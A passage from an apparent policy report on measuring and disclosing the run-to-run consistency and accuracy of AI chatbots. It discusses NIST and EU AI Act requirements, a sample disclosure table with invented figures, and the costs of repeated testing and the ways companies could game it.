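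The researchers who devised the outcome consistency score objected to this treatment in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They also asked for reports to include each task's variance across runs and the effect of rewording prompts. Their main reason was that developers can target failures only if the failures recur on the same tasks.

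The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published similar advice for outside testers in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends several runs per question, intervals on the results, and records of the model version, provider, prompts and settings. It warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Testers choose the number of runs and the score, so a report could follow the advice without giving an every-time rate.

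Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and how they measured it. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and decisions about public benefits. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because its answers to factual questions vary.

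Article 15 doesn't set a maximum rate of changed answers. A provider could argue that a system with 60% accuracy in every run performs consistently, even if 16% of its results change each time. Someone who received two different answers about the same benefit might reasonably disagree.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Providers should therefore check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date.

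### A proposed disclosure

A company could publish on a single page enough information for a buyer to judge both accuracy and stability. The example below adds a rewording test to the 1,000-question test from earlier in this section. All the figures are invented, and the intervals are at the 95% level.

| What to disclose | Example | Why a buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model | Help-desk chatbot; snapshot dated 1 October 2026; tested 12–14 October | The result applies only to this version |
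| Settings | Default temperature and reasoning effort; web search off; full system prompt published | Other settings may give other results |
| Questions and runs | 1,000 questions, five runs each, all counted | Shows that nobody picked the best run |
| Marking | One judge model; people checked 200 marks and agreed with 97% | Marking errors can look like instability |
| Mean accuracy | 60.0% (57.4% to 62.6%), for similar questions | Allows comparison with other products |
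| Marks that differ between two runs | 16% | Shows how often a repeat changes the result |
| At-least-once rate | 75% in five runs | Shows which answers the model can sometimes produce |
| Every-time rate | 45% in five runs | Shows how often a user can expect a correct answer every time |
| Mismatch rate | 12% (8% to 17%), from 200 questions with four checked rewordings each | Shows whether the original wording is typical |
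| Results by topic | Pensions: 150 questions, 52% correct, 34% every time | An average can hide a weak topic |
| Next test | Within two weeks of any change to the model, prompt or search | Old figures may not apply to a new version |

The company should publish how it creates and checks the rewordings, so that others can repeat the test with their own questions. It should also report wrong answers and refusals separately.

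Each interval needs a note saying what it covers. The author checklist in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) is a useful guide to what researchers should state: which source of variation an error bar describes, how they calculated it, and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. In the 1,000-question example, "60% ± 0.9" could describe the spread between runs and "60% ± 1.3" the standard error after five runs. Without a note, a reader could easily mistake either for a 95% interval.

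Accuracy on a single topic is imprecise when the topic has few questions. Vilar and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 50% on "Stakeholders & Customers" with every prompt, compared with about 97% on the whole test with its better prompts. This may reflect a real weakness, but the topic had only eight questions. Four correct answers out of eight are compatible with a true accuracy from 16% to 84%.

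Results for individual questions would be more useful still, because they let readers recalculate every score and find errors in the answer key. One question in the Scrum test asked where a team should record the most helpful improvements it identifies when reviewing its work. All the models chose the next Sprint Backlog, the plan for the team's next period of work, but the answer key gave the Product Backlog, the overall list of work. Under the official guide, the most important improvements may go into the next Sprint Backlog, so Vilar and colleagues judged the question ambiguous. Totals alone would make this look like a consistent mistake by the models.

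### Objections to the disclosure

The most obvious objection to repeated runs is cost. Five runs of 1,000 questions require 5,000 answers and, in the simplest procedure, 5,000 marks, and reasoning models can make each answer expensive. But a company that already runs a test once can measure the share of changed results with one extra run. With 1,000 questions, an estimate of 16% from two runs would be accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points. The company could then do all five runs on only a random sample of the questions.

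Messing's safety test also suggests that a modest design achieves most of the possible improvement. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%. Even nine times the cost may be too much for a charity or a small firm, and the International Network acknowledges that what testers with limited money should prioritise is an open question. For factual answers, a second run and a few checked rewordings seem the best place to start, because the variation they reveal cannot be calculated from a single run.

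Companies could also game the results. If a company ran the test in the example ten times and published only the best score, that score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. A company could also train its model on the published questions or store the answers to them, which would make the product look accurate and stable. Stating the number of runs in advance and reporting all of them prevents companies from publishing only their best score. Keeping the questions private while publishing the method makes it harder to prepare a model for them, particularly if an independent tester writes the questions. Messing estimates that averaging over prompts and judges reduces the range available for gaming by about 43%.

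A model that declined every question would have a mismatch rate of zero, so the disclosure includes the mismatch rate alongside accuracy and the every-time rate.

Results also age quickly. A company may replace the model within weeks, and a buyer may then rely on figures for a version that no longer exists. Reporting the date and snapshot name makes this visible, and a re-test can show whether the new version is different, provided the re-test is large enough. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, a single run of each model could reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more, and ten runs reduced this to 7.5. A company that finds "no significant change" on a small test should report how large a change it could have missed. For a product that changes every few days, even a quick re-test may come too late, and the buyer would do better to keep a small set of questions and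 run it regularly.

Companies may test with settings that users never see. A developer might use the highest reasoning effort and a carefully written prompt, while the public chatbot uses a faster setting and different hidden instructions. Such a test is a fair measure of what the model can do, but not of how the product behaves. The company should test the product with its default settings and report results from special settings separately. If it won't disclose its settings, an outside tester can still ask the public product the same questions several times and publish the share of answers that change.
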